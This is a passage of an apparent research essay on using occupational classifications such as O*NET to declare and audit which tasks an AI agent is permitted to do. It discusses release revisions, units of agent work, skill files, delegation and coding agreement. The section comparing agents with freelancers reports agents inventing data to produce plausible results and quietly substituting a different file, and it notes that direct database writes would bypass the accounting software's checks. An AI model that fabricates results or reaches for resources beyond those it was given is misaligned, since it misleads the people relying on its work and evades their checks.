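| Editors | July 2017 | Waiting emerging task | 9 years |
| Proofreaders | July 2016 | Waiting emerging task | 10 years |
| Statistical assistants | July 2015 | Waiting emerging task | 11 years |

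Release 31.0 may have updated some of these. Some could still plausibly be ten years old, however, because the Department of Labor reports that by May 2023, 115 of the 853 occupations with published survey data had been updated only once.

The emerging task for systems analysts, "Write code to perform desired actions", is very broad. New emerging tasks have no task ID in O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file, so an operator who wanted to declare this one would have to quote its text and name the release.

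### A quicker route through AI

Release 29.3 (May 2025) introduced a source that combines AI with subject experts. Lewis and colleagues tried it on drones because O*NET listed job titles such as "Drone Operator" but had no task statements about using drones. They gave GPT-4 the description and task list of each of the 923 occupations and asked for emerging tasks that the list lacked. This cost less than $40 and produced 9,366 suggestions, from which they selected 103 about drones.

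Two analysts removed 41 of the 103 candidate tasks (40%) for faults such as repeating an existing task or being unlikely in that occupation. They turned the rest into 62 proposals, and 12 drone experts judged these in four groups. The experts rated 56 of the proposals as already relevant. Four proposals were dropped as not important enough, and three were postponed. O*NET added the remaining 55, or 53% of the original 103, to the emerging tasks of 55 occupations.

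The experts came from a college program that teaches drone operation, so they presumably knew the technology better than they knew some of the occupations. In later surveys, O*NET will ask workers in each occupation to rate the tasks.

A similar project could add tasks about AI agents fairly quickly, but the new tasks would probably describe the work of people who supervise agents rather than duties that only agents have.

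The task list as a whole barely grows. O*NET had 18,796 task statements in release 29.0, 18,797 in release 30.0 and 18,838 in release 31.0. Additions and removals can cancel out in these totals, but release 31.0 made a net addition of only 41 statements even though it renewed the ratings of more than a fifth of the occupations. The emerging task file holds another 338 new or revised statements that are not yet in the main list.

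### New editions of the occupation lists

The lists of occupations change less often than the task data, but many entries change at once. O*NET's list follows the SOC, whose last two editions date from 2010 and 2018. When O*NET moved to the 2018 edition in release 25.1, it added 62 occupations, changed the code, title or description of 345, and added or updated task statements for 127. The previous move changed less. O*NET left the data of 838 occupations as it was and combined data from other occupations in six cases.

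Agencies also adopt a new edition at different times. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC Implementation Schedule*, the Occupational Requirements Survey starts using the new codes in 2019 and the Employment Cost Index in December 2022. During those three years, a SOC code without its edition year could be ambiguous.

ISCO is the most stable of the three classifications, since its current edition dates from 2008. ESCO changes more often, and even a minor release can affect a bound, as with the revised skill links in version 1.2.1.

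### What a revision does to a declaration

If a company declares O*NET entries without naming a release, and its software always looks them up in the newest release, the effect of a revision depends on what O*NET changes.

**O*NET drops a task.** O*NET used to keep a task if at least 10% of respondents considered it relevant, but raised the minimum to 25% in release 29.0. Besides the 80 occupations with new ratings, the change affected 466 task statements in another 228 occupations, where the work itself had not necessarily changed. If a company's bound permits its agent to do one of the dropped tasks, the agent may suddenly have to stop.

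Dropping a task can also widen a bound. The invoice agent's operator could permit the activity "Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions" but exclude the task "Reconcile records of bank transactions". If O*NET dropped the task, the exclusion would no longer match anything, but the activity would still cover bank records. The agent could then reconcile them without anyone at the company having decided to allow it.

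**O*NET rewords a task.** In release 28.3, O*NET revised task statements in 39 occupations to update its language about people with disabilities, which probably wouldn't change what an agent may do. But some revisions would. Task 20734, for mechanical engineers, is to investigate equipment failures and "recommend remedial actions". A revision that O*NET proposed in 2024 has "recommend or perform remedial actions". If O*NET adopts it under the same number, an agent whose bound cites that number would be allowed to carry out repairs as well as suggest them.

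Rewording can narrow a permission too. One of the interior designers' tasks is to subcontract work such as making and installing furnishings, and a proposed revision would change this to reviewing contractors' bids for that work. An agent allowed to hire a contractor under the old wording might only be allowed to compare bids under the new one.

O*NET has proposed splitting the potters' task of mixing and applying glazes into two tasks, one for mixing and one for applying. Its file lists the old task's number, 21211, as the origin of both. If only one of the new tasks keeps that number, an existing declaration that cites it will no longer permit the other.

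**O*NET adds a task to an occupation.** O*NET lists "Review and approve payroll for employees" as an emerging task for facilities managers. Suppose a company has declared that its building-maintenance agent may do the work of a facilities manager. If a quarter of the managers in the next survey consider the task relevant, O*NET will keep it, and the agent's bound will include approving payroll even though the company hasn't changed its declaration.

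**O*NET can link a task to another activity.** In release 31.0, analysts updated the detailed activities of 205 occupations. A company whose bound permits "Maintain financial or account records" might use O*NET's links to determine which tasks this covers. If analysts then linked the task of changing suppliers' bank details to that activity, the company's software would start to allow that task. The activity's label would stay the same, so an auditor who read only the label would miss the change.

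When the SOC splits an occupation in two, the operator has to decide whether its agent needs both. Permitting both keeps the old permission but may include work the agent never did. A merger is more dangerous, because updating a declaration from the old code to its successor permits the work of both former occupations.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is to name the release, for example "O*NET 31.0, task 20734". O*NET archives past releases, so an auditor can look up the wording that applied when the company wrote the declaration. Naming the release takes the company almost no effort, but it makes work for everyone who reads the declaration. O*NET's web service provides only the latest data, so a bank that deals with many agents would have to store old releases itself and compare declarations that cite different releases.

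Old releases can be awkward to use. In release 24.2, O*NET removed its files on "green" tasks and referred developers to the archived release 24.1. In release 30.3 (May 2026), it reorganised the database, renamed files and published a table to help developers convert from the old structure. Software that reads declarations from several years would need to handle both structures.

A company can also copy the text of each entry into its declaration, which O*NET's Creative Commons licence allows, so that people can read the permission without looking anything up. The declaration needs to say that the copied text prevails if O*NET later changes the entry. But copying an activity's label doesn't preserve its links to tasks, and copying an occupation's title doesn't preserve its task list. To preserve the list for bookkeeping clerks, the company would have to copy all 28 tasks.

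Neither measure lets the company benefit from improvements, so it also needs to review its declarations from time to time. Software can compare the old and new entries and flag those whose text, number or links have changed. A person then decides whether to accept each change, and the old version should apply until then. Otherwise, the agent might gain a permission before anyone has reviewed the change.

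For the invoice agent, this is a small job because its declaration cites only six O*NET entries. A company with 200 agents of similar complexity would have 1,200 citations to check, although many would probably refer to the same entries. Reviewing once a year, after the main release, would catch most changes to tasks. The company would notice others late, such as the rewording in release 28.3, but the delay would do little harm if its declarations named a release.

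### Is slow change an advantage?

Slow change is convenient for contracts and audits. During a three-year contract, about a third of O*NET's occupations would get new survey data at 100 occupations a year, or about two thirds at the rate of release 31.0. An auditor could therefore often find the wording of an old declaration unchanged in the current task list. However, a rule change, such as the higher relevance threshold, can affect occupations that are not due for a survey.

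Legal documents can outlast even a classification that changes slowly. O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, but in 2023 the Department of Labor counted 23 references to the dictionary in federal regulations, including rules on disability and immigration. The department has to work with the agencies that still use the dictionary. Some agencies have switched to O*NET, and others are considering it. A contract that names an old O*NET release could create the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone has to keep that release readable for as long as the contract lasts.

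Slow change does little harm to an agent that does long-established work, such as the invoice agent. It is a serious disadvantage for newer kinds of agent, whose operators may have to describe the work in their own words for years before O*NET has a suitable task. An operator can make a fast-changing vocabulary stable by naming a release, but has no comparable way to get terms that a slow one lacks.

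## Do agents divide work as the classifications do?

An operator that has found suitable O*NET entries and named their release still has to connect them with what its agent does. The invoice agent's log might list a dozen commands for a single invoice, none of which would read like an O*NET task statement. An auditor would have to decide which commands together make up "Match order forms with invoices" and whether any of them goes beyond that task.

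### Five units of agent work

Agents' work comes in units of very different sizes. The table compares five of these units with a task statement, using invented examples for the invoice agent.

| Unit | What it is | Example | Beside an O*NET task statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One command that the agent's software carries out | Read one row of the purchase ledger | Much smaller |
| Delegated subtask | A piece of work that the agent gives to another agent | Extract the lines of a scanned invoice | Usually smaller |
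| Skill file | Written instructions for one kind of job | How to match invoices with orders | Often about the same size |
| Session | Everything between a user's first request and the end of the exchange | Process this morning's invoices, then explain a tax rule | From part of a task to several tasks |
| Finished output | What the user takes away | A list of mismatches | A product, not an activity |

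A skill file, like a task statement, describes a kind of work that can recur. The other four units are single events, so someone has to decide what kind of work each one is. Subtasks are especially hard to classify because the main agent chooses their size as it works. It might ask a sub-agent to read one page or to process every invoice from one supplier, and the operator can't match these requests to O*NET entries in advance.

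### From clicks to steps

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares the steps that agents and workers take. The researchers recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a logo. They chose the tasks to represent five skills common in the 2,131 computer tasks that Shao and colleagues had selected from O*NET.

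Recordings of people averaged 981 actions, even after the researchers merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, and recordings of agents averaged 34. Much of this difference comes from how actions are recorded, because an agent can type a whole file in one action, while a person's typing appears as many short phrases. Each agent product also has its own set of commands, so a bound that listed permitted tool calls would suit only one product.

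The researchers needed larger units to compare the two groups. Their software looked for big changes between consecutive screenshots that might mark a new step, such as a switch from a browser to a code editor. A language model then merged neighbouring segments that served the same purpose and wrote a goal for each resulting segment. For example, widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders became one step, formatting the sheet. Repeating this produced a tree with the assigned task at the top and clicks at the bottom.

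An O*NET task statement would belong near the top of such a tree. One top-level step in the study, to create and edit presentations about a stock analysis, could pass for a task statement. The steps below it included setting up the environment and creating the slides. An occupation's task list probably wouldn't mention the setup, although the agent can't do the job without it.

An auditor could use a tree like this to compare a log with a declaration. The software records the actions, but a model divides them into steps, so the auditor would partly be checking the model's summary. On average, though, a model judged 98% of agents' steps to be distinct from their neighbours, compared with 84% of people's.

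Wang and colleagues also matched each agent's steps with a person's, and measured how many steps had a counterpart and how many of those came in the same order. They describe the alignment as promising. The methods were much less alike, because the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design, where people mostly worked by eye in graphical software.

This difference in method usually doesn't affect an O*NET label, because most task statements don't mention the method. But some do, such as the one cited in the invoice agent's declaration, which is about debiting and crediting accounts "using specialized accounting software". If the agent instead wrote a program that changed the ledger's database directly, a strict reader would say it had gone beyond the permitted task. This matters in practice because the accounting software may check entries, and a direct change would bypass those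 checks.

The agents also did things within a task that few employers would accept. Some invented data to produce a plausible result, and some looked for a different file when they couldn't read the one they had been given. The models behind them date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do this less. But an agent that fills gaps in an attendance record with invented figures still appears to be checking attendance data, so an auditor would have no reason to object based on the label alone. For the substitute file, the log of tool calls would show where it came from, and a limit on which resources the agent could use could have blocked it.

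Handing work to AI also changed the work left for people. About a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools. Workers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process were 24.3% faster and kept roughly the same steps. Those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. A bound that covers only the agent's task leaves out this checking, which the operator still has to assign to someone.

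### Skill files and task statements

The strongest evidence that agents' units of work can match O*NET's comes from skill files. A skill file, such as the community-written one for processing invoices, begins with a short description of what the skill does and when the agent should use it, followed by full instructions.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, wanted to measure which occupations' work people have already built agents to do. A chat log can show that someone tried AI for a task once, but a person who writes a skill file has decided on a procedure and expects to use it again. The paper argues that skill file descriptions are as abstract as O*NET task statements, because both state what to do and leave out how.

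The researchers started with about 3.8 million skill files from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and could retrieve the content of about half. They removed files that had no instructions or whose descriptions were under 100 characters or not in English. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove descriptions unrelated to work. After duplicates were removed, 887,568 descriptions remained.

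A different model turned each description into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for 17,951 O*NET task statements. Lee and colleagues compared every description with every task by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. They combined the results in two stages:

- a task's score = the average of its similarities to all the skill descriptions
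- an occupation's score = the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on important tasks

The scores of the 748 occupations ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, with an average of 0.11. Management analysts (0.192), technical writers (0.182) and computer programmers (0.175) were among the highest. Tapers, who seal the joints between plasterboards, and oral surgeons had the lowest score, 0.041, and roofers had 0.048.

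These numbers look low because each task's score is an average over all the skill descriptions, including those that have nothing to do with the task. If 1,000 descriptions matched a task perfectly and the other 886,568 each had a similarity of 0.10, the task would score only 0.101. The index is useful for comparing occupations, as Lee and colleagues intended, but a task's score doesn't show whether any skill matches it well.

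The ranking suggests that skill files and task statements are about the same kinds of work, at least in office jobs. The score for first-line supervisors of construction workers is harder to interpret. At 0.161, it is almost as high as the 0.163 for general office clerks. Some people may have written skills for construction schedules and budgets, but the score could also come from words about planning and coordination that appear in skills for different work.

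The claim about equal size rests on the researchers' argument rather than on the embeddings, because an embedding mainly captures what a sentence is about. "Match invoices with orders" and "manage accounts payable" would probably have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject, although the second would permit far more. A direct test would be to ask people whether each skill and its closest task statement cover the same amount of work.

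The choice of files also favoured a match. GPT-4o mini had instructions to exclude descriptions that covered only an agent's setup and no occupational task. These skills probably fit O*NET worst, and some may involve the agent-only work that the classifications lack. The minimum length of 100 characters may have worked against a match, because many task statements are shorter. The one about matching order forms with invoices has about 70 characters. Skill descriptions may be longer partly because they also specify when to use the skill, which task statements don't.

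Lee and colleagues point out that most people who publish skill files are technically skilled early adopters. Their index had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with a measure of how people use Claude, compared with 0.56 with a measure of what AI could learn to do. Published skills are therefore a poor guide to what most agents do. This matters less for a deployment bound, which needs to describe only one agent.

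The marketplace for Manus, an agent product, already assigns O*NET occupation codes to about 90% of its skills. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis on these skills and found similar patterns, but ignored the codes because one skill often supports tasks in several occupations. An accountant or a biologist could use a skill for cleaning up spreadsheets, for instance. Detailed work activities might suit such skills better, since O*NET designed them to apply across occupations.

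An operator could add O*NET task IDs to its skill files to help an auditor connect each file with the declaration. But a skill file contains instructions for doing a job and doesn't prevent the agent from doing others. An agent with only a skill file for matching invoices could still pay a supplier if its tools allowed it to.

### How many labels one request needs

Users don't divide their requests by task statement. Lee and colleagues note that one task can take several sessions and that one session can combine several tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, still sorts conversations by O*NET task. In one edition, the conversations covered more than 3,000 different tasks, about a sixth of O*NET's list, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. A single label is adequate for counting the main kinds of use, but it can hide a session's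 other tasks, which a bound on what an agent may do also has to cover.

Tests of AI agents give some idea of how many labels one request needs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped about 10,300 tasks, sampled from the 72,342 in 43 benchmarks, to two hierarchies based on O*NET. The first covers domains of work and has 23 job families at its top level, such as business and financial operations. The second covers skills, and the 41 entries at its lowest level correspond to O*NET's generalized work activities. GPT-5 read each sampled task and listed every path through the two hierarchies that the task touched.

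| Labels per benchmark task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| More than one domain | 77.1% |
| More than three domains | 8.5% |
| One skill | 27.0% |
| Two or three skills | 40.4% |
| Four or more skills | 32.6% |

Most benchmark tasks therefore cross at least one boundary between domains. This is a problem for an operator that declares an occupation, because its agent may need to do work from another job family to finish a single request. The figures for skills are more striking because generalized activities are O*NET's broadest terms. If a third of the tasks need four or more of these, a declaration in narrower terms would often need a longer list.

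The exact shares depend on the method. GPT-5 had to find every relevant path, so it may have included minor activities. But Wang and colleagues note that many benchmarks simplify real work, so an actual request might involve more activities. The invoice agent needed five task statements and a detailed activity for a job that its operator would describe in one sentence.

An operator may also want to permit only part of a task. Wang and colleagues' benchmark study measured a task's complexity by the number of small steps in its tree, and found that agents' success rates fell sharply with complexity, even in software engineering. If an agent is too unreliable at a whole task, they suggest giving it a simpler part, such as implementing one loop of a learning algorithm instead of the entire algorithm. It makes sense to delegate such a part, but there is no reason for O*NET to list it, because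 no worker's job consists of it. The operator can still declare the larger task and add a limit that restricts the agent to one part, as "note and report only" did for mismatches.

### What the label leaves open about delegation

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) began to measure, separately from the task, how much autonomy users gave Claude and whether they used it for work, education or personal purposes. The Economic Index of June 2026 added a classifier that identifies the main output of each conversation, such as a report, an explanation or an app.

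Anthropic made this change because people increasingly use Claude for long jobs that it does mostly by itself. A year earlier, most use was conversational, so a transcript showed fairly well what a person was getting from the model. In Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude can work independently for hours, the user may write very little, so the output gives a clearer idea of what the session was for.

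The classifier sorts outputs into more than 30 categories and found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. These categories apply equally well to private life, which occupational labels don't cover. Personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Of the plans and strategies, 44% were for work and 49% were personal, such as travel itineraries.

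These outputs, like Upwork's product categories, would be a poor basis for a permission. They are more useful for supplementing task labels, for example by specifying that an agent may deliver a draft report but not a published one.

A user's occupation is a poor guide too. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions. The survey doesn't represent all users, and it left out those with few sessions. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Managers seem to use Claude for other parts of their work, and many respondents named judgment and management as things AI can't do. If a company stated that its managers' assistant may do a manager's tasks, it could permit decisions nobody wants the assistant to make and omit much of what the managers ask for.

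The report also compares how much users delegate for the same kind of output. A classifier rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations had low ratings because the request largely determines the answer, while games, websites and presentations had higher ratings because they leave Claude many more choices.

For 26 of 31 types of output, autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of it came from the different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

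Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher even among conversations that all used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model lines, so the difference isn't only due to its users choosing the most capable models more often. The product seems to affect delegation more than the model does. The difference is small on a five-point scale, and a model assigned the ratings by reading each conversation, but it can be large in practice, as in the numbers of prompts for blog posts.

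A task label doesn't determine how much the agent decides. Two companies could cite the same O*NET task to declare that their agents write blog posts, even if an employee at one corrects the draft a dozen times while someone at the other types one sentence and publishes the result. To judge the chance of an unchecked error, a reader needs to know which arrangement applies.

A declaration could include a level of delegation for each task, perhaps adapted from the four-level scale that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used to rate O*NET tasks. Their level for partial delegation would suit the first company, but the declaration would also have to specify what the person does, because reviewing a blog post's spelling is very different from deciding whether to publish it.

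### The user's goal and the AI's action

A label that fits the subject of a conversation may describe either the user's goal or what the AI does to help. If a clerk asks a chatbot how to correct a ledger posting, the clerk's goal is to maintain financial records, but the chatbot only explains a procedure.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately. They studied conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. For each conversation, GPT-4o first summarised the goal and the action separately, both in the style of an O*NET activity. Software then ranked O*NET's intermediate work activities by similarity to each summary. Finally, GPT-4o decided which activities matched the goal and, in a separate series of prompts, which matched the action.

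In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. In 96%, fewer activities appeared in both sets than in only one. Some of this could be noise from classifying the two sets separately, since the boundaries between activities are often unclear. But the differences follow a pattern, in that users mostly wanted to learn, communicate or write something, while the AI's activities tended to begin with verbs such as "provide", "explain" and "assist".

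The AI also had more activities than the user, averaging about six against three. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Microsoft's assistant for companies, found a similar ratio in 105,000 conversations from February 2026, with an average of 3.26 activities for the AI and 1.68 for the user. Both averages are lower than in the first study, possibly because the later one considered only the 20 most likely activities for each side. Gathering data, financial work and administrative tasks were more typical of users' goals, and giving advice and information was more typical of the AI's actions.

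A permission should name the AI's action, because the operator controls that action and a log can record it. A label for the user's goal may describe something the AI can't do. When a cook asks how long to roast a chicken, the goal is to prepare food, but a text-based AI can only give advice. For this reason, Tomlinson and colleagues gave less weight to activities that include physical tasks when they estimated which occupations' work AI could perform directly.

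Recording a user's goal as the AI's permitted task is riskier when the AI can act on that goal. A company might record "pay suppliers" as the permitted task of a chatbot that helps finance staff do this. The wording is harmless while the chatbot only answers questions, but if the company later connects it to the payment system, the same wording permits it to send money. Both Microsoft studies covered only chats, and Counts and colleagues left out what the assistant did inside documents and emails. When agents carry out the work themselves, the user's goals and the agent's actions probably overlap more, so an operator could easily confuse the two.

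However, a bound made up only of actions can be too narrow. If the AI performs about two activities for each one the user performs, an operator who thinks mainly about the goal will tend to forget some of the supporting work. The invoice agent, for example, may have to explain a mismatch to a colleague as well as find it. Before writing the bound, the operator could run the agent on sample requests, list the activities it performs and decide which to permit.

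The goal can still help limit what an agent may do. Permission to read supplier records would cover both checking an invoice and compiling a list of suppliers for a competitor. An operator could let the agent read a supplier's record only to check an invoice that the company has received. This limit is easier to audit than a general statement of purpose, because an auditor can look for an invoice from the same supplier for each record the agent opened.

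## How consistently can people and models assign the labels?

An operator chooses the labels for its declaration before the agent starts work, from a written description of what the agent is supposed to do. If a second person read the same description and chose different labels, an auditor could not rely on either set. This could well happen, since reasonable readers could disagree about many of the invoice agent's actions even when the labels were fixed.

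Researchers call anyone who sorts texts into categories a coder, and now use the term for language models too. They usually test a set of categories by having two coders sort the same texts separately and comparing the results.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of texts for which both coders chose the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others, because two coders who choose that label most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

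- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 task descriptions and decide whether each task is routine or needs a manager's approval.

| | Second coder: approval | Second coder: routine |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: approval | 2 | 8 |
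| First coder: routine | 8 | 82 |

The coders agree on 84 of the 100 descriptions. Each marks 90% of them as routine and 10% as needing approval, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. At least one coder marked 18 of the tasks for approval. These are the tasks the company cares about most, and the coders agree on only two of them.

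*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports the same raw agreement, 84%, but a much higher kappa, 0.73. Two of the researchers separately sorted 25 tasks from a benchmark for software agents into three categories, according to how thoroughly the benchmark checks the results, and agreed on 21. Their final codes were spread more evenly over the categories (12, 10 and 3 tasks), so chance would have produced agreement of only about 40%.

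The researchers then clarified the definitions that had caused the disagreements. A third researcher, who had not seen the earlier codes, agreed with the final codes on all 25 tasks. This is encouraging, but the definitions had been clarified using these same 25 tasks, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on new tasks.

Kappa also has limits when labels are used to state permissions. Basic kappa weights all disagreements equally, so confusing "check payments" with "release payments" counts the same as confusing two kinds of filing. If both coders make the same mistake, kappa counts it as agreement.

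### Coarse and fine codes

Two coders who agree on a four-digit ISCO code also agree on its first three digits, but the reverse isn't always true. Agreement therefore stays the same or rises as the codes get shorter. For example, if one coder chooses software developers (2512) for a coding agent and another chooses applications programmers (2514), they disagree at four digits but agree at three, because both codes belong to group 251.

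Shortening the codes doesn't help with the invoice agent, because a coder who chooses bookkeepers (3313) and one who chooses accounting clerks (4311) disagree from the first digit. Where shorter codes do improve agreement, they also lead the operator to permit too much. Group 251, for example, also includes systems analysts and web developers, whose work the coding agent may have no reason to do.

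Models that assign codes have the same difficulty. People had to check a model's suggestions even for the crosswalk between ESCO and O*NET, where the model could compare careful descriptions of each occupation. A company's own account of its agent would be harder to code.

Anthropic's first Economic Index paper (2025) is an early example of using a model to assign O*NET labels to conversations, a method many researchers have since used. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) describe it in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review for the O*NET program. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET's task statements, then calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that appeared in the conversations. Tomlinson and colleagues later used a similar method to study Bing Copilot.

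Such studies can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. If a model confuses two similar tasks about equally often in both directions, the total for each hardly changes. But in a declaration, a single wrong label can permit an action the operator never intended.

### Eighteen work activities

Hua and colleagues faced the trade-off between agreement and precision when they wanted a standard way to state what kind of work a benchmark tests. They judged O*NET's detailed and intermediate activities too fine for consistent labelling. The generalized activities were broad enough but didn't divide work the way they wanted, so they made a new list from O*NET's task statements.

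| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| All task statements in O*NET 30.2 | 18,796 statements |
| Only occupations that need medium to extensive preparation | 12,611 statements |
| Without mainly physical, performing or routine clerical tasks | 12,464 statements |
| After a stricter filter for grouping | 8,372 statements |
| Automatic grouping by similarity of meaning | 108 clusters |
| Review by the researchers | 18 work activities |

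GPT-5.5 helped screen the tasks, and the researchers made the final decisions. To decide what to exclude, they drew three batches of 100 tasks and added exclusion categories until the list stopped growing at 12. Before grouping the remaining statements, they had each one rewritten without professional jargon, so that a nurse's record-keeping could be grouped with an accountant's.

The division into 108 clusters was less clear-cut than it sounds. The software first classed more than half of the statements (4,487 of 8,372) as belonging to no dense cluster, then assigned them to the clusters they fitted best. When the researchers repeated the grouping with another common method, the two groupings only partly matched, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical grouping.

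Claude Opus 4.7 proposed labels for the clusters, and experts reviewed them. The researchers rejected the lists from the first three rounds, which had 38, 39 and 16 activities. A fourth round produced 19, with inspection and investigation as separate activities. The researchers then merged a cluster of 93 clinical and nursing support tasks into "procedure-execution", which left 18. Of all 12,464 statements, the researchers labeled 1,732 "analysis" and only 30 "rule-enforcement".

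Another team could reasonably derive a different list from the same tasks. This matters little for a deployment bound, as long as everyone applies the same published list in the same way.

Hua and colleagues tested the labels by giving two reviewers 18 cards, one for each activity, with about four hand-picked example tasks on each. Without seeing the labels, one reviewer correctly named the activity on 15 cards and the other on 16. Once they had the definitions, both matched all 18. An operator's job is harder than this test, because an operator has to label a single description that may fit two activities or none. The reviewers had several examples of each activity, and when matching 18 cards to 18 labels, they could match the last few by elimination.

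A smaller exercise was closer to that job. Members of the team separately described one task from each of three benchmarks, including its work activity. The first two members fully agreed on the activity for only one task and partly agreed on the other two. After they clarified the definitions, a third member fully agreed with the final version on two of the three tasks. Three tasks are too few to estimate a rate of agreement, but because these coders had helped write the list, people who hadn't would probably agree less.

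### Labels that people confuse

The project's website, *The O*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, explains how to distinguish activities that people often confuse. The table gives three of these distinctions, with invented cases in which an operator might be unsure which activity applies.

| Activities | Distinction | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and appraisal | Inspection checks something against rules; appraisal judges its quality or value | Deciding whether damaged goods justify a lower price |
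| Administration and record-keeping | Administration maintains resources and processes; record-keeping changes or retrieves official records | Moving a supplier to a different payment schedule |
| Advising and representation | Advising recommends something to a person; representation speaks or acts for someone | Writing a reply to a supplier that an employee may or may not read first |

The full definitions don't always separate the activities. Inspection means checking a current state "against rules, standards, or specifications", while appraisal means judging something "against a standard". A coder who relied on the word "standard" could choose either. The distinction between advising and representation is clearer and matters more for permissions, since a company may let an agent suggest an answer but not make a commitment.

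The reviewers' comments suggest that the weakest boundary is between procedure-execution and record-keeping. An agent that posts invoices does both, because it follows a prescribed procedure and creates a new record. Two companies might therefore declare different labels for identical agents.

The researchers also used ESCO to check whether the 18 activities would fit a list of work that had not been used to create them. They took 5,826 ESCO skills that are essential to at least one occupation in ISCO's groups for managers, professionals and technicians. All but 96 fitted one of the activities. Many of the 96 were personal traits, subject knowledge or languages rather than activities. The website reports this check, but the paper's latest version omits it.

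A failure rate of 1.6% is good evidence of coverage but weak evidence of consistency, because almost any skill will fit somewhere in a list of very broad activities. The check doesn't show whether two people would assign a skill to the same activity.

Even if everyone assigned these labels identically, the labels would not be suitable as permissions by themselves. "Record-keeping" includes creating and updating an organisation's official records, so permission to do it would cover both posting an invoice and changing a supplier's bank details. This breadth does no harm in Hua and colleagues' benchmark, where the labels only name the kind of work.

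### Flagging tasks that may need a person

An operator could name the work and also flag tasks that the law or a profession reserves for people. Flags seem easier to assign than labels chosen from a list of thousands, because each flag needs only a yes or no, but the result depends heavily on the method.

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) searched 4,577 O*NET task statements for words suggesting that an agent could not do the whole task alone. They looked for four kinds of obstacle: personal contact, legal or professional accountability, physical presence, and emergencies or exceptions. Their keywords flagged 632 tasks (13.8%). A longer set of patterns, which added words such as "consult" and "approve", flagged 1,142 (25.0%). They call the second method semantic, but it also works by matching text.

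If the longer set keeps every flag from the shorter one, the two methods give the same answer for 89% of the tasks, mainly because most tasks have no flag under either method. But the longer set flags 81% more tasks, a difference an operator would notice immediately if each flag required a manager's approval.

Some of the keyword errors were serious. The keywords missed "Sentence defendants in criminal cases", a task for judges that few people would leave to an agent, but flagged a health information task because it mentions "diagnosis-related groups", which hospitals use for billing. The longer set catches the judges' task because it includes the word "sentence", but that word could also flag a task about editing a sentence. Gupta and Kumar recommend that future studies use language models in several passes and compare the results with experts' ratings of at least 200 tasks.

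### Rating restriction separately from difficulty

A task can be easy for an AI even though only a licensed person may do it. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), therefore rates each task on three separate scales: how much reasoning it needs, how hard it is physically for a machine, and how far rules restrict it. The restriction scale has five levels, from no barrier, through customers' expectations, professional standards and statutes, to acts such as sworn testimony that by definition require a human being.

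Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated 23,850 pairs of a task and one of its detailed work activities. All three used the same instructions of about 5,200 words, which included a test question for each boundary between levels. For example, the question for the lowest level of reasoning is whether the worker would need a manual at all. When the models disagreed, each read the others' reasoning and rated the pair again.

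To see how repeatable this was, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran the whole procedure three times on 420 tasks.

| Scale | Pairwise agreement before the second round | Pairwise agreement after it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| Physical difficulty | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Restriction | 71.1% | 98.3% |

Restriction had the lowest agreement at first and by far the highest at the end. The researchers say this is because one model often noticed a rule that another had missed, and reading its reasoning resolved the disagreement. However, the agreement figures are raw percentages, and some of the agreement must be due to chance. Tasks at the two lowest levels of restriction account for about 80% of working time in the United States, so a coder who always chose low levels would often be right.

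The final figure shows only that the same models with the same instructions will usually reach the same answer again. Different models can disagree, and in a comparison covering 18 occupations, they classified between 11% and 44% of tasks as restricted. Two honest companies that each relied on a single model could therefore produce very different declarations for the same work.

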